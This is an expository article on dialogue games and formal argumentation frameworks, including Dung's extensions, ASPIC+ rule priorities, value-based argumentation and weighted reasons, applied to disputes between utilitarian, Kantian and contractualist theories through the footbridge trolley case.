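# Dialogue games between rival moral theories

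## What is a dialogue game, and how can moral theories play one?

A dialogue game is an exchange of arguments under fixed rules about who may say what, when the exchange ends and who has won. Philosophers devised such games to study logic and fallacies, and computer scientists adopted them in the 1990s for work on legal argument, tutoring programs and software agents that have to reach agreement with one another. The players can argue about the safety of a car, the guilt of a defendant, or right and wrong. In a game about right and wrong, each player can speak for a moral theory, a general account of which acts are right and why. The rules provide a public record of what each side has asserted, conceded and taken back, which a reader can use to work out where the two sides disagree. They shouldn't be expected to end a dispute like the one between utilitarians and Kantians, which has lasted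 more than two centuries.

### Three moral theories

Utilitarianism judges acts by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines its classic form as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, summed over everyone, than any other act available to the agent. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, counted only pleasure as good in itself and only pain as bad in itself. On this view, a promise made yesterday has no weight of its own, and breaking it is wrong only because of the harm that will result.

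Kantian ethics starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that morality is a requirement of reason that binds all rational agents, whatever they want. The formulation that most of its sympathisers find attractive forbids treating humanity, in oneself or others, merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a passenger who uses a taxi driver to get across town. This is permissible if the passenger behaves in a way the driver could consent to, such as by paying the agreed fare.

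Contractualism, in the narrow sense, is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf. Many people's small complaints therefore cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, whereas utilitarians do add complaints up.

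Theories conflict over a case when they give different verdicts on the same act. Suppose an agent can either lift a great burden from one person or give a much smaller benefit to each of many people who are already better off. If there are enough of them, the utilitarian sum favours the many, while Scanlon's one-by-one comparison favours the single person. Theories can also agree on the verdict but conflict over the reasons for it. Both the utilitarian and the contractualist condemn torture, and the utilitarian does so because of the suffering. The contractualist replies that the same injuries from a lightning strike would be morally less bad, so suffering cannot be the only reason torture is wrong. It also matters that another person inflicted the suffering, and that the victim could reasonably reject any principle that allowed this. This disagreement doesn't change the verdict on torture,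 but people carry their reasons from one case to the next, so two people who condemn torture on different grounds may well disagree about something else.

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the conflict is shallower than it looks, and that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism (which judges acts by the rules whose acceptance would make things go best) coincide. His argument required dropping Scanlon's restriction that objections come only from single persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many contractualists would see this as giving up the core of their view. Parfit's argument also concerns rules, so it does not settle the disagreement between a Kantian and a utilitarian who judges each act directly, which is the disagreement in the footbridge example below.

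### The parts of a game

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main games of this kind and describes the parts they share. In its running example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he answers that it has an airbag. She concedes that it has one but claims that the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul concedes that newspapers have reported this but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga doesn't answer that point and instead offers a different reason, the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim.

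The players here are a proponent, who defends the statement at issue, and an opponent, who doubts it. They use five moves: claim, why, since, concede and retract. Each move has a fixed effect on the speaker's commitments, which are the statements the speaker has made or conceded and must defend or withdraw. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitments, retracting a statement removes it, and asking why adds nothing. A player who argues "this, since that" becomes committed to at least the reasons offered, and in many systems to the conclusion as well. By the end, Paul is committed to the statements about the airbag, the newspaper reports and the unreliability of newspapers. He is no longer committed to "my car is safe", but he isn't committed to "my car is not safe" either, because retracting a claim doesn't assert its opposite.

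A player's commitments are public and need not match the player's beliefs. An accused man can defend his innocence throughout a trial while knowing that he is guilty. Likewise, whoever speaks for Kant in a moral game need not be a Kantian, and anyone can see from the record what follows from the statements, whether or not any player believes them.

The protocol is the set of rules that determines which moves a player may make at each point. It usually lets a player answer "why?" with a reason or a retraction, and answer a reason by conceding it or asking "why?" in turn. Many protocols also allow counterarguments. A player may argue for the opposite conclusion, as Olga does when she cites the top speed, or grant the premises but deny that they support the conclusion, as Paul does when he dismisses the newspapers. In *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons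 (2001) sort the rules into five groups: how a dialogue starts, which utterances are available, when a player may or must use them, what they commit the speaker to, and when the dialogue ends. Under a typical rule of the third kind, a player who has asserted a statement must retract it before asserting its negation.

A dialogue ends when no legal move remains, so it may never end if players can bring in any premise they like and the opponent can keep asking why. Moral theories face this problem because each rests on some principle (that well-being is what counts, say, or that persons are ends in themselves) for which its defender may have no further reason to give. The game's designer has to decide whether the opponent may still ask "why?" about such a principle.

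The rules of a dialogue game also determine its outcome. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the outcome depends on the players' commitments. In a two-party game, the proponent wins once the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins once the proponent retracts it. If neither happens, nobody wins. In other games the outcome can differ from what the players will admit, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. The result can also be computed from the arguments the players have made. These rules don't cover strategy, which is left to the players, so a theory can lose a game because its advocate argued badly.

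A theory that loses may also have to give up little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, and most pairs of these claims are logically independent. A utilitarian who has to retract the claim that only pleasure is good can keep the other ten and continue the game.

### Persuasion, deliberation and inquiry

In 1995, the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six main types by their starting situations and goals. Negotiation, information-seeking and quarrelling matter little here, but persuasion, inquiry and deliberation are worth distinguishing.

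A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinion, and each party tries to persuade the other. In an inquiry, the parties work together to answer a factual question that none of them can yet answer. A deliberation begins with a need to act. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that participants in a deliberation start with no fixed position on what to do, and that they may properly appeal to goals and values, which would be out of place in an inquiry. They also expect proposals to change under criticism. For example, if someone objects that a law permitting euthanasia would invite abuse by malicious relatives, the law can be amended to require that the patient be of sound mind and have given prior consent. A group that pools its members' knowledge can also find a good option for which no member had a sufficient argument beforehand.

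An argument between moral theories can take any of these forms, and it can switch between them partway through. Two advocates who each defend a verdict are engaged in persuasion, which succeeds only if one of them backs down. If they stop to check a disputed fact, they have started an inquiry within that dialogue. If they have to make a decision together, they are deliberating, and they may succeed without either giving up their theory if they find an act both can accept. It seems to us a mistake to judge every moral dialogue by whether someone backs down, although that standard is built into the classic games.

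### From Lorenzen to Prakken

Scholars were already studying rule-bound disputation in the Middle Ages. The modern study of dialogue games has two beginnings, one of them in the late 1950s, when the German philosopher Paul Lorenzen, later with his student Kuno Lorenz, proposed to explain logic itself as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives a small example. The proponent states "if p and q, then p". The opponent challenges this by granting "p and q". The proponent asks for the left half, and the opponent has to state p. The proponent can now state p too, and the opponent loses because they have no move left.

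A statement is logically valid in this system only if its proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent does. A single win is not enough, because the opponent may have made a poor choice. It is even weaker evidence in a moral dialogue, where no one can list in advance all the arguments an opponent might bring.

The other origin of dialogue games is Charles Hamblin's formal dialectic of 1970 and 1971. Hamblin wanted to study fallacies, which are faults in how people argue with each other as much as faults in inference, so he gave each player a public store of commitments. Jim Mackenzie's game of 1979 added a rule that silence implies consent, so a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law adopted games of this sort from the early 1990s, arguing that fair procedure governs legal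 reasoning as much as logic does. In 2006, Prakken reviewed the rival systems that had accumulated within one common scheme, and complained that few people had proved anything about how they behave.

### Which arguments survive

Computing a result from the arguments put forward requires a rule for which of them to accept. Most later work takes its rule from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments paired with a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. This definition leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their premises, their wording and any weights inside them.

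The remaining definitions build on one another.

- A set of arguments is free of conflict if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is free of conflict and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no further arguments can enlarge while keeping it admissible. Every framework has at least one, and it may have several.
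- The grounded extension is the smallest set that is free of conflict and contains exactly the arguments it defends. Every framework has just one, and it may be empty.

The grounded extension of a finite framework is easy to find by hand. One starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds whatever the current set defends, until there is nothing new to add. Dung describes this as the outlook of a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what the framework requires. A preferred extension represents a bolder position that a person can hold consistently and defend against every attack, even if someone else can do the same for the contrary view.

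*A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) connects assumption-based argumentation to dialogue games. Two agents take turns contributing rules, assumptions and grounds for attack, which together form a shared framework. The opening claim succeeds if it is acceptable in that framework. Success therefore depends on what the agents choose to say, and the model allows them to withhold information or invent rules they do not hold.

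### The footbridge

The test case comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1976 paper named the "trolley problem", according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). In the Oxford Philosophical Society's retelling of the version in Thomson's 1985 article, a runaway trolley is about to pass under a footbridge and kill five people on the track. You are standing on the bridge and would throw yourself in front of the trolley, but you are not heavy enough to stop it. The large man next to you is heavy enough. If you push him off the bridge, he will die and the five will live.

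The utilitarian's argument (U) is that one should push the man, because pushing him kills one person but saves five. The Kantian's argument (K) is that one should not push him, because that uses a person merely as a means. The man has not agreed to anything, and the plan uses his body as a brake. The two conclusions are incompatible, so U and K attack each other.

Each argument has an attacker, so the procedure for the grounded extension has nothing to start from and returns the empty set. The set {U} is admissible because U attacks its only attacker, and {K} is admissible for the same reason. U and K conflict, so {U} and {K} are two separate preferred extensions. Dung gives a well-known example with the same structure: Nixon was a Republican and so not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and so a pacifist. A sceptical reasoner concludes nothing about Nixon or about the push. This is awkward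 for the person on the bridge, who will in practice follow K just by standing still, though the framework has given K no support.

Adding a second theory that opposes pushing does not resolve the standoff, because Dung's definitions give no weight to the number of theories on each side. A contractualist might add an argument C against pushing, on the grounds that people could reasonably reject a principle that licenses killing one person to save others. C and U attack each other, so the preferred extensions become {U} and {K, C}, and the grounded extension is still empty.

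A fact can break the deadlock. Suppose, leaving C aside, that someone puts forward F, the claim that the fall would not stop the trolley. F attacks U, because U depends on the five being saved. The grounded extension includes F at the first step, because nothing attacks F, and K at the second, because F attacks K's only attacker, U. The resulting set, {F, K}, is also the only preferred extension. Dung's paper opens with the same pattern. Two people whose countries are at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition. Neither can win until one adds that the other's government is terrorist, which would justify the refusal.

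As a persuasion dialogue with the five moves above, the exchange might run as follows. The utilitarian is the proponent, and "push" is the claim at issue. The protocol allows more than one move per turn.

| Move | Utilitarian's commitments | Kantian's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The utilitarian claims "push" | adds "push" | no change |
| 2. The Kantian asks why | no change | no change |
| 3. The utilitarian argues "push", since "pushing saves the five" and "the act with the best outcome is right" | adds both reasons | no change |
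| 4. The Kantian argues "do not push", since "pushing uses the man merely as a means" and "no one may do that" | no change | adds the conclusion and both reasons |
| 5. The utilitarian concedes "pushing uses the man merely as a means" | adds the conceded statement | no change |
| 6. The Kantian claims "the fall would not stop the trolley" | no change | adds the claim |
| 7. The utilitarian asks why | no change | no change |
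| 8. The Kantian answers, since "the man is too light" | no change | adds the reason |
| 9. The utilitarian concedes both statements about the fall | adds both | no change |
| 10. The utilitarian retracts "pushing saves the five" and "push" | removes both | no change |
| **Standing at the end** | the act with the best outcome is right; pushing uses the man merely as a means; the man is too light; the fall would not stop the trolley | do not push; pushing uses the man merely as a means; no one may do that; the man is too light; the fall would not stop the trolley |

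The Kantian and the utilitarian reach a standoff at move 4. The concession at move 5 does not weaken the utilitarian's position, because someone who thinks only consequences count can accept the Kantian's description of the push and deny that it matters. The Kantian makes progress only at move 6, with a point about weight and momentum that has no Kantian content and that the Kantian's own argument did not depend on.

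Under the rules of pure persuasion, the retraction at move 10 ends the game and the Kantian wins. But the victory is narrow, because the last row of the table still lists "The act with the best outcome is right" and the fact about the fall among the utilitarian's commitments. The utilitarian can now use both to argue against pushing, since a push would leave six people dead instead of five. The players agree about what to do on this bridge but disagree about why, as they did over torture.

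The man's weight can also defeat only U, not K. Suppose an engineer argues (G) that the man is heavy enough after all. G attacks F, and nothing attacks G. The grounded extension shrinks to {G}, and the preferred extensions are {G, U} and {G, K}. The physics now favours the utilitarian, but the two sides are back where they started, because K never depended on whether the trolley would stop.

One might also challenge K. If everyone knows that the fall would achieve nothing, it is no longer clear that pushing the man uses him as a means to anything. The Kantian may need to put the objection differently, perhaps by saying that the man could never consent to such a death. The framework does not represent this difficulty, because it contains no information about K's premises and includes an attack on K only if somebody states one.

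## How is a moral theory turned into arguments?

An argument in Dung's frameworks has no parts, so the frameworks don't show what K, the Kantian's argument against pushing the man off the footbridge, depends on. Showing this requires writing each theory in a form that makes clear how it gets from facts to verdicts. Researchers have used rules ranked by priority, a template for arguments about action, and reasons with numerical weights. These encodings can give different verdicts on the same case, and a Kantian has reason to reject some of them.

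### Rules with priorities

ASPIC+, a formalism that Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil developed from about 2010, builds arguments out of premises and rules. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. A defeasible rule only creates a presumption, which further information can overturn, and moral principles usually enter as defeasible rules. Two are enough for the footbridge:

- r1: if an act saves more lives than it costs, do it.
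- r2: if an act uses a person merely as a means, do not do it.

Each premise counts as an argument by itself. When existing arguments satisfy a rule's conditions, applying the rule produces a longer argument that contains them. For example, the premise "pushing saves more lives than it costs" is an argument, A1, and applying r1 to it gives A2, which concludes "push". The premise "pushing uses the man merely as a means" is B1, and r2 extends it to B2, which concludes "do not push".

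A2 and B2 attack each other because their conclusions are contradictory. An attack succeeds, and is then called a defeat, unless the attacker is weaker than its target. One common method treats the argument whose last rule has the lower priority as the weaker one. With no priority between r1 and r2, both attacks succeed, and the result is the earlier standoff between U and K. If r2 ranks above r1, only B2's attack succeeds, and the grounded extension is {A1, B1, B2}, which includes the conclusion not to push. If r1 ranks above r2, the grounded extension is {A1, B1, A2}, which includes the conclusion to push. A1 and B1 appear in both sets because nobody disputes them. The moral disagreement is entirely about how to rank r1 and r2, and ASPIC+ does not determine that ranking.

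An opponent can also attack a premise, or the step from a premise to a conclusion. Suppose the man agrees to be pushed. His consent stops r2 from applying, though it is not an argument for pushing him. Logicians call this kind of attack undercutting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls such a fact a disabler and gives the example of coercion, which may prevent a promise from being a reason to do anything.

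Writing out the premises also shows when two arguments share a premise. B1 plausibly rests on the same premise as A1, that the man's body would stop the trolley, because a push that achieves nothing hardly uses him as a means. If the players establish that the fall would not stop the trolley (F), this defeats the shared premise and everything built on it, including A2 and B2. The grounded extension then contains only F, and the Kantian has to state another objection to a pointless push, such as a rule against killing.

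### A template for arguments about action

Both r1 and r2 go from a description of an act to a verdict in one step. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, divide that step into parts. They begin with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a traveller has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train will arrive by then, so the traveller decides to catch it. A person can accept both premises and still decide not to take the train, because there may be another way to get to London, catching the train may rule out something better, or the journey may have bad side effects. Atkinson and colleagues therefore follow Douglas Walton in treating the argument as a presumption, which stands until someone asks a critical question that its proponent cannot answer.

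They also found the word "goal" too coarse. Someone in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia might say that he is catching the train to be in London by 4.30, to see his friend, or because friendship requires it. The first answer would let him drive to London instead, the second would let him say goodbye at Heathrow without going into the city, and the third would let him settle for a phone call and an apology. The template separates these levels: in circumstances R, do action A, which leads to new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V.

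In the footbridge case, a utilitarian can argue that when a trolley is heading for five people (R), you should push the man (A) so that the trolley stops (S) and the five survive (G), which promotes the value of life (V). A Kantian can reply that pushing him demotes another value, respect for persons.

Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen critical questions and sort them by how they could be settled. Four concern what is true, seven concern what is best, and five concern how the parties represent the problem. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a seventeenth question, whether other people could act in a way that changes the result. The table below splits the questions about what is best into two rows, because an objection that values clash needs a different reply from an objection that there is a better alternative.

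| Dispute | Typical critical questions | On the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Are the circumstances as described? Does the action have the stated result? | Would the man's body stop the trolley? |
| Value | Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value or another one? | Does pushing him fail to respect him? |
| Alternatives | Could another action achieve the same result, goal or value? | Could you shout to the five instead? |
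| Representation | Is the stated result possible? Is the value a legitimate one? | Is the number of lives saved something to promote at all? |

The recommended order is to settle facts and representation before values and alternatives. An inquiry can settle the facts, but rational people who have all the information may still disagree about values. Value-based frameworks are designed to handle these disagreements by letting each party rank the values for itself.

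The Kantian's objection fits two rows of the table. It could be that pushing demotes respect for persons, or that lives are not the kind of thing one adds up and promotes. Atkinson and colleagues expect disputes over representation to be infrequent, since their model assumes that the parties have already agreed on meanings. That is reasonable for two software agents planning a medical treatment, but much of the dispute between moral theories is about which values are legitimate. A designer who fixes the list of values before play begins therefore settles part of that dispute in advance.

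A more technical difficulty is distinguishing between acts that lead to the same result. In the 2006 version, a goal is a statement that is true or false of the resulting state, and values attach to goals. Suppose that you stand still, and the man loses his balance, falls and stops the trolley. He is dead and the five are alive, just as if you had pushed him. The template must then assign the same values to both results, unless the description of the state includes something like "someone has used the man as a means". The handbook chapter attaches values to transitions between states, but the values a transition promotes still depend only on its starting and ending states. Writing the act's history into the state solves the formal problem, but it also makes the wrongness of the push one of its results, which a Kantian may well object to.

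The template has proved awkward for people to use as well. Atkinson and colleagues used it to build a dialogue game with 25 kinds of utterance. They concluded that casual users would struggle because they had to know the underlying theory to pick the right move. Their second system, a web forum called Parmenides, instead leads users through a fixed series of questions.

Arguments from real debates have to be translated before they fit any template. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022), Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli classifies arguments from the debating website Kialo. One is that access to legal abortion improves women's health and safety. It has no stated conclusion, so Bezou-Vrakatseli supplies one (that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion) and classifies the result as an argument from positive consequences. This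 is a natural reading, but the speaker might have meant that women are entitled to safe care, in which case the translation has changed the moral theory behind the argument.

### Weighted reasons

A priority determines which reason wins but not by how much. Many philosophers prefer to speak of weights. Chris Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* separates two tasks that this metaphor conflates. Weighting reasons means finding out how much each one matters, and weighing them means combining them into a verdict. An account of weighing is like an equation in which the weights are variables that still need values.

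Tucker gives each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is how strongly it tends to make an act permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it tends to make a permissible act required. The pleasure of a dinner out can justify spending money that would do more good at a charity, but it does little to require anyone to go. If each reason had only one weight, dining out and donating would both be permissible only if the reasons for them tied exactly (or, on some views, were too different to compare precisely).

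Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, turn this theory into an argumentation framework. Each reason supports one option as compared with one alternative, and carries two numbers, neither of them negative. For each pair of options, Yu and colleagues add up the justifying weights (JW) and requiring weights (RW) on each side. Option *a* is permissible relative to option *b* when

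JW(*a* over *b*) ≥ RW(*b* over *a*).

If the inequality fails, *b* beats *a*. The options are compared in pairs, as in a tournament, and an option is permissible overall only if no alternative beats it. To get a framework of Dung's type, Yu and colleagues treat the options themselves as arguments and say that *b* attacks *a* when *b* beats *a*. The permissible options are exactly the arguments that nothing attacks.

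Their main example comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep your promise (Café), save the child and suffer severe burns (Save), or stand and watch (Bystander). Yu and colleagues use Tucker's numbers:

| Comparison | First option (JW, RW) | Second option (JW, RW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
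| Café and Bystander | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | Café beats Bystander |
| Café and Save | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | neither beats the other |
| Save and Bystander | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | neither beats the other |

Café and Save are permissible, and Bystander is not. Surprisingly, the promise rules out standing by but the child's life does not, because avoiding burns counts in favor of Bystander only in comparison with Save. You would avoid the burns at the café too, so they don't excuse choosing Bystander over Café.

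This is stricter than Dung's grounded extension, which also includes options that accepted options defend. Yu and colleagues prove that the two coincide if each option keeps the same reasons, with the same weights, in every comparison, and all the reasons are of one type (for instance, each has equal justifying and requiring weight). These conditions are not necessary, since the two sets also agree in Kamm's case, where the burns change weight. If the reasons and weights stay constant in this way, at least one option is always permissible when every reason has equal justifying and requiring weight, or when every reason has more justifying than requiring weight.

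In the footbridge case, if each life saved has a weight of 1 on both scales, saving five people gives pushing the man a weight of 5 on each. The duty not to use the man, counting his death as part of it, supports standing still. The result depends on the weight this duty has on each scale.

| Weights of the duty (JW, RW) | Is pushing permissible? | Is standing still permissible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
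| 4, 4 | yes, 5 ≥ 4 | no, 4 < 5 | you must push |
| 6, 4 | yes, 5 ≥ 4 | yes, 6 ≥ 5 | you may do either |
| 6, 6 | no, 5 < 6 | yes, 6 ≥ 5 | you must not push |
| 4, 6 | no, 5 < 6 | no, 4 < 5 | whatever you do is wrong |

Neither r1 nor r2 could express the permission to do either, at least not without further rules. But the table also shows that the results depend heavily on the numbers, which an account of weighing does not supply. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge who has to award custody of a child. The child's bond with the father weighs 7 and 3, the better school near the mother weighs 6 and 2, and both awards are permissible. The judge breaks the tie by comparing margins, 7 − 2 against 6 − 3, and chooses the father. When a parent asks for shared custody, the parents' ability to cooperate is given weights of 1 and 4, and shared custody loses to both other options.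 Swapping those two weights makes shared custody permissible. Yu and colleagues say that their numbers are illustrative, and it is hard to see how a judge would find out whether the right pair was 1 and 4 or 4 and 1. A machine might learn weights from decided cases, but those weights would then reflect whatever theory guided the decisions.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between requiring and justifying weight. Selim Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that it is "not in good standing". If Berker is right, only the rows with equal weights in the footbridge table make sense.

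### How many lives would be enough?

With weights of 4 and 4, the five lives outweigh the duty by 5 to 4. Four lives would equal it, and three would fall short of it. Raising the duty's weight to 1,000 only moves the threshold to 1,001 lives. If r2 is ranked above r1, no number of lives is enough, because the premise of r1 is just that pushing saves more lives than it takes, and saving a million more doesn't make the argument any stronger.

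According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing one innocent person to save two is wrong, but doing so to save a billion is presumably permissible. Weights can easily represent both judgements. Rules can too, if one adds a rule r3, "if an act saves a billion lives, do it", and ranks it above r2, though it is awkward to explain why the threshold is a billion.

Weights can also imitate a strict priority, but only if they are not simply added. For example, saving lives could count as a single reason whose weight rises with each life but never reaches 4. Other reasons may also fail to add up. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter only through the misery they cause, and that basic reasons which do not overlap always add up.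 The lives of five different people seem to be five such reasons. Anyone who accepts Tucker's principle and gives the duty a finite weight therefore has to accept that saving some number of lives would justify the push. Contractualists would dispute that the lives add up in this way.

So a Kantian who thinks the prohibition is absolute cannot accept additive weights, whatever the numbers. Some Kantians may tolerate a threshold, but even they have reason to hesitate about adding weights, because Kant held that things have a price and can be exchanged for an equivalent, while persons have dignity and no equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his categorical imperative among the possible exceptions to the rule that moral theories weigh competing considerations.

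Giving r2 strict priority produces the right verdict for the absolutist, but perhaps for the wrong reason, because it still treats A2 as a good argument that loses. A Kantian might prefer to say that saving lives is no argument at all for using someone. ASPIC+ can express this as a rule that undercuts r1: "if an act uses a person merely as a means, r1 does not apply to it". The undercutter defeats A2 whatever the priorities are, so B2 stands even for someone who ranks r1 above r2. The utilitarian then has to challenge the undercutting rule itself, which seems to us the right thing for the two sides to argue about.

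Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason is close to this. Suppose you promise your partner to consider only your daughter's good when you spend a bonus. The pleasure you would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but you may not act on it. Critics object to the implication that you should sometimes act against the balance of reasons. Utilitarians object to the footbridge verdict on much the same grounds.

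### Does writing down a duty make it a consequence?

Consequentialists hold that values should be promoted. The objection to the template is that entering "respect for persons" as a value turns the Kantian into a consequentialist who promotes an unusual value. Using weights may be open to the same objection.

Philosophers sometimes deliberately convert a moral theory into a ranking of options, a process they call consequentializing. They look for a ranking under which the acts the theory permits are always the highest-ranked ones available. A Kantian ranking could place every option in which the agent uses a person below every option in which the agent does not. Some philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, suggest that every plausible moral theory can be rewritten in this way.

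Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, argue that there are limits to representing a moral theory as a ranking of options, using an example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake. A polite guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. No ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it. One can always redescribe the options to include the situation ("the medium piece when a bigger one is available"), but if every option can occur in only one situation, the ranking just repeats the theory's verdicts one by one.

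Dietrich and List propose representing a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. This representation keeps the theory's reasons as well as its verdicts. Two theories can include the same properties and differ only in how those properties matter. For example, both might hold that only violations of rights matter. On one theory, fewer violations always outweigh more, so an agent who must violate either one right or two should violate one. Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". On a stricter theory, an option is permissible only if it violates no rights, so the same agent has no permissible option.

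On their test, a theory is consequentialist if it counts only properties that an option has in every situation, such as the total welfare it produces. Using someone merely as a means does not seem to be such a property, because the same shove can use a man as a brake in one situation and save him from a falling beam in another. A consequentializer can reply that these are different options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues that politeness is not an intrinsic property of a biscuit, so a realistic model has to describe the alternatives in more detail. The test's result therefore depends on how much the modeller includes in the option and how much in the situation.

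The charge of consequentialism has mixed success against the three encodings. It fails against r2, which forbids an act under a description and ranks no outcomes. It succeeds against weights if each option has one fixed total, because the totals then rank the options and the permissible ones are those with the highest total. It also fails in Kamm's case, where Save ties with both Café and Bystander but Café beats Bystander, because no consistent ranking of the three options has that pattern.

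The template is the most open to objection. Suppose five other people are about to push five men off bridges, and you can stop them all by pushing a sixth man yourself. If respect for persons is a value to promote, the utilitarian may ask whether pushing would promote it better than standing still, and the Kantian has no good answer. The question has no force against r2, because r2 applies to your push regardless of what the push prevents. The Kantian can repair the value by narrowing it to "that I use no one". But one push today might keep you from five tomorrow, so the value must be narrowed again to "that I use no one now", which just restates r2.

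Dreier thinks the choice between theories that agree in all their verdicts matters little. Dietrich and List compare this to the view that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations, and reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should want more. The choice also makes a practical difference in a dialogue game, because the encoding determines what an opponent may ask and what counts as an answer. Two encodings of Kant's theory that give the same verdicts can therefore leave the Kantian with different commitments after an opponent first asks "why?".

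## Can parties who rank values differently persuade each other?

Two players can agree on the facts of a case and on how to write down their arguments, but still disagree because one cares more about saving lives and the other about respect for persons. In the early 2000s Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, designed an argumentation framework and a dialogue game for disputes like this. He found two ways such players can persuade each other. Some arguments survive under every ranking of the values, and defending one claim can commit a player to a ranking that supports the opponent's claim. Neither way helps in the footbridge case, but both work in a case about a diabetic who takes someone else's insulin.

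### Arguments and their audience

Bench-Capon took his central idea from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. Perelman's *The New Rhetoric*, written with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, treats every argument as addressed to an audience whose values partly determine whether it succeeds. Perelman denied that people who oppose each other over a decision must have made "some error of logic or calculation". Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) gives the example of taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and even that the effect would be good, so they disagree only about which good matters more.

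Some evidence suggests that persuasion is more likely between people who express similar values. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) reports this association in online discussions on a broad range of topics. The association doesn't show that shared values caused the persuasion, since people who value the same things may also believe the same facts.

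A value-based argumentation framework adds three things to Dung's arguments and attacks: a set of values, an assignment that gives each argument the one value it promotes or defends, and a set of audiences. An audience is simply a ranking of the values, so two people with the same ranking count as the same audience. The ranking determines which attacks succeed:

*a* defeats *b* for an audience if *a* attacks *b* and the audience does not prefer *b*'s value to *a*'s.

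An attack fails only when the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of the attacker. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. To find which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail for it and applies Dung's definitions to the rest.

On the footbridge, the utilitarian's argument for pushing the man (U) promotes life, and the Kantian's argument against it (K) promotes respect for persons. Ranking these values, like ranking r1 and r2, gives each audience a definite verdict, which is to push if it puts life first and not to push if it puts respect first.

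Bench-Capon proved more generally that if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value, an audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension, and it is nonempty. Any cycle must then include at least two values, so at some point an argument with the lowest-ranked of those values attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A finite framework without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension.

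Both conditions matter. Someone who cannot rank life against respect still faces the original standoff. A cycle also remains when all its arguments appeal to the same value, as when a rescuer can save either of two people but not both, and both arguments appeal to life. Bench-Capon thinks most such cycles come from faulty reasoning and the rest are paradoxes or real dilemmas, which no ranking of values resolves.

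### Accepting an argument under every ranking

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. Bench-Capon calls an argument indefensible if no audience accepts it. In the footbridge case, U and K are both subjectively but not objectively acceptable.

Taking values into account can lead parties to agree on an argument that is not acceptable under Dung's definitions. Let X attack Y, Y attack Z, and Z attack X. None of the three is acceptable under Dung's definitions. Suppose X promotes one value while Y and Z promote another. An audience that prefers X's value disregards Z's attack, so it accepts X. An audience that prefers the other value disregards X's attack on Y. Y then defeats Z, which was X's only attacker, so this audience accepts X too.

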